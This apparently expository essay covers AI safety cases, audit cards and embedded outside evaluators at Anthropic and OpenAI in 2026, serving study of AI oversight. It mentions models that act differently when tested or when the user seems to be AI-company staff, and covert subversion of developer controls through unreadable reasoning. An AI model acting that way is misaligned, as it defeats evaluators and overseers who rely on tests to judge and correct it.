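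The bank might claim that its assistant's decisions won't depend on postcodes next year. Its evidence is 3,000 pairs of applications, differing only in the postcode, with no change of decision in any pair. The argument needs three further claims:

- the test applications resemble next year's;
- the assistant treats tests and ordinary applications alike;
- the vendor won't change the model.

Each of these claims needs separate evidence. If the assistant is C, the second claim is false, and a reviewer can now see that the 3,000 pairs do not support it.

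Writing the claims separately also shows how doubts add up. If the bank is 95% sure of the first claim, 90% sure of the second and 80% sure of the third, the probability that at least one is false could be as high as 5% + 10% + 20% = 35%. The probability that all three are true could therefore be as low as 65%.

Lee and colleagues explain why this method, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is difficult to apply to AI. Engineers traditionally start from a specification and a list of known hazards, but developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it. There may be no correct answers to test against, so a safety case often argues that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The vendor of a purchased model may also change it without notice, which would defeat the bank's third claim.

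Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, including test results, mechanistic evidence, expert judgement and data from use. A developer can use any of them in a safety case, and can present a weak argument as neatly as a strong one. But a safety case lets critics see which step of the argument to challenge.

An audit card records the circumstances of an audit. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every report state who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. One useful item is an expiry condition, such as further training of the model, after which readers should stop relying on the result.

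These details affect what a negative finding means. "We found no hidden objective" is weak evidence from a team that had two days and could only chat with the model. It is stronger evidence from a team that had the weights and training data for two months, because that team would have been more likely to find a hidden objective if there was one.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated but only 0.35 for access and resources. Thirteen reports gave no information about access, and none gave a full account. Seventeen gave no information about how auditors were chosen and paid. Only 12 stated any assumptions, which are needed to connect a test to ordinary use. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, and reports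 published since early 2025 may be better.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei offered them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

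Publication soon became a point of dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

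On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The fullest published terms are those for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the second at length.

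| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; limited contact with staff who aren't pre-approved |
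| Publication | No veto by Anthropic; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The list of restrictions in the last column comes partly from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In it, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

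Auditors have to take the company's word for claims they lack the access to check. OpenAI says that Astra's architecture hasn't made its reasoning harder to read. If Anthropic said the same of a new model, METR couldn't check the claim directly without seeing the architecture. Apollo can publish an important fact it hears from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which at least shows them where evidence is missing.

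Apollo is to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to defeat its developer's controls:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests don't elicit it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence that it had not tried. The first claim requires training records, the second requires outputs, and the other two mainly require evidence about process. None of the claims concerns the model's internals. Goodfire will study those, primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish.

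Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. An outsider could use the result to decide how much weight to give those tests when reading OpenAI's next system card.

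Publication rights matter because a company that can withhold unfavourable reviews makes its favourable ones less informative. Suppose an evaluator would support a safety claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A favourable report then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3. If the company could secretly commission three such reviews and publish only a favourable one, a false claim would get a favourable report about 66% of the time, and that report would multiply the odds by only 1.5. Announcing each review beforehand largely prevents this, since readers would notice if the report never appeared.

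Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, is in that tier. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

Redactions are less damaging if someone independent has read the redacted text. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version, assessed the company's redactions, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on private evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, and promised to review it again if the public version changed in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. Readers can check METR's reasoning and record,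 but for the evidence they can't see, they must still trust an evaluator that Anthropic chose.

Some critics doubt that this trust will survive daily contact. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors a desk among the staff invites "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares the worry but thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. No programme can give auditors both daily conversation with staff and complete distance from them.

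A model may also behave differently when its evaluator works inside a company. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI company. An embedded evaluator using a staff account should therefore repeat some tests posing as an ordinary customer.
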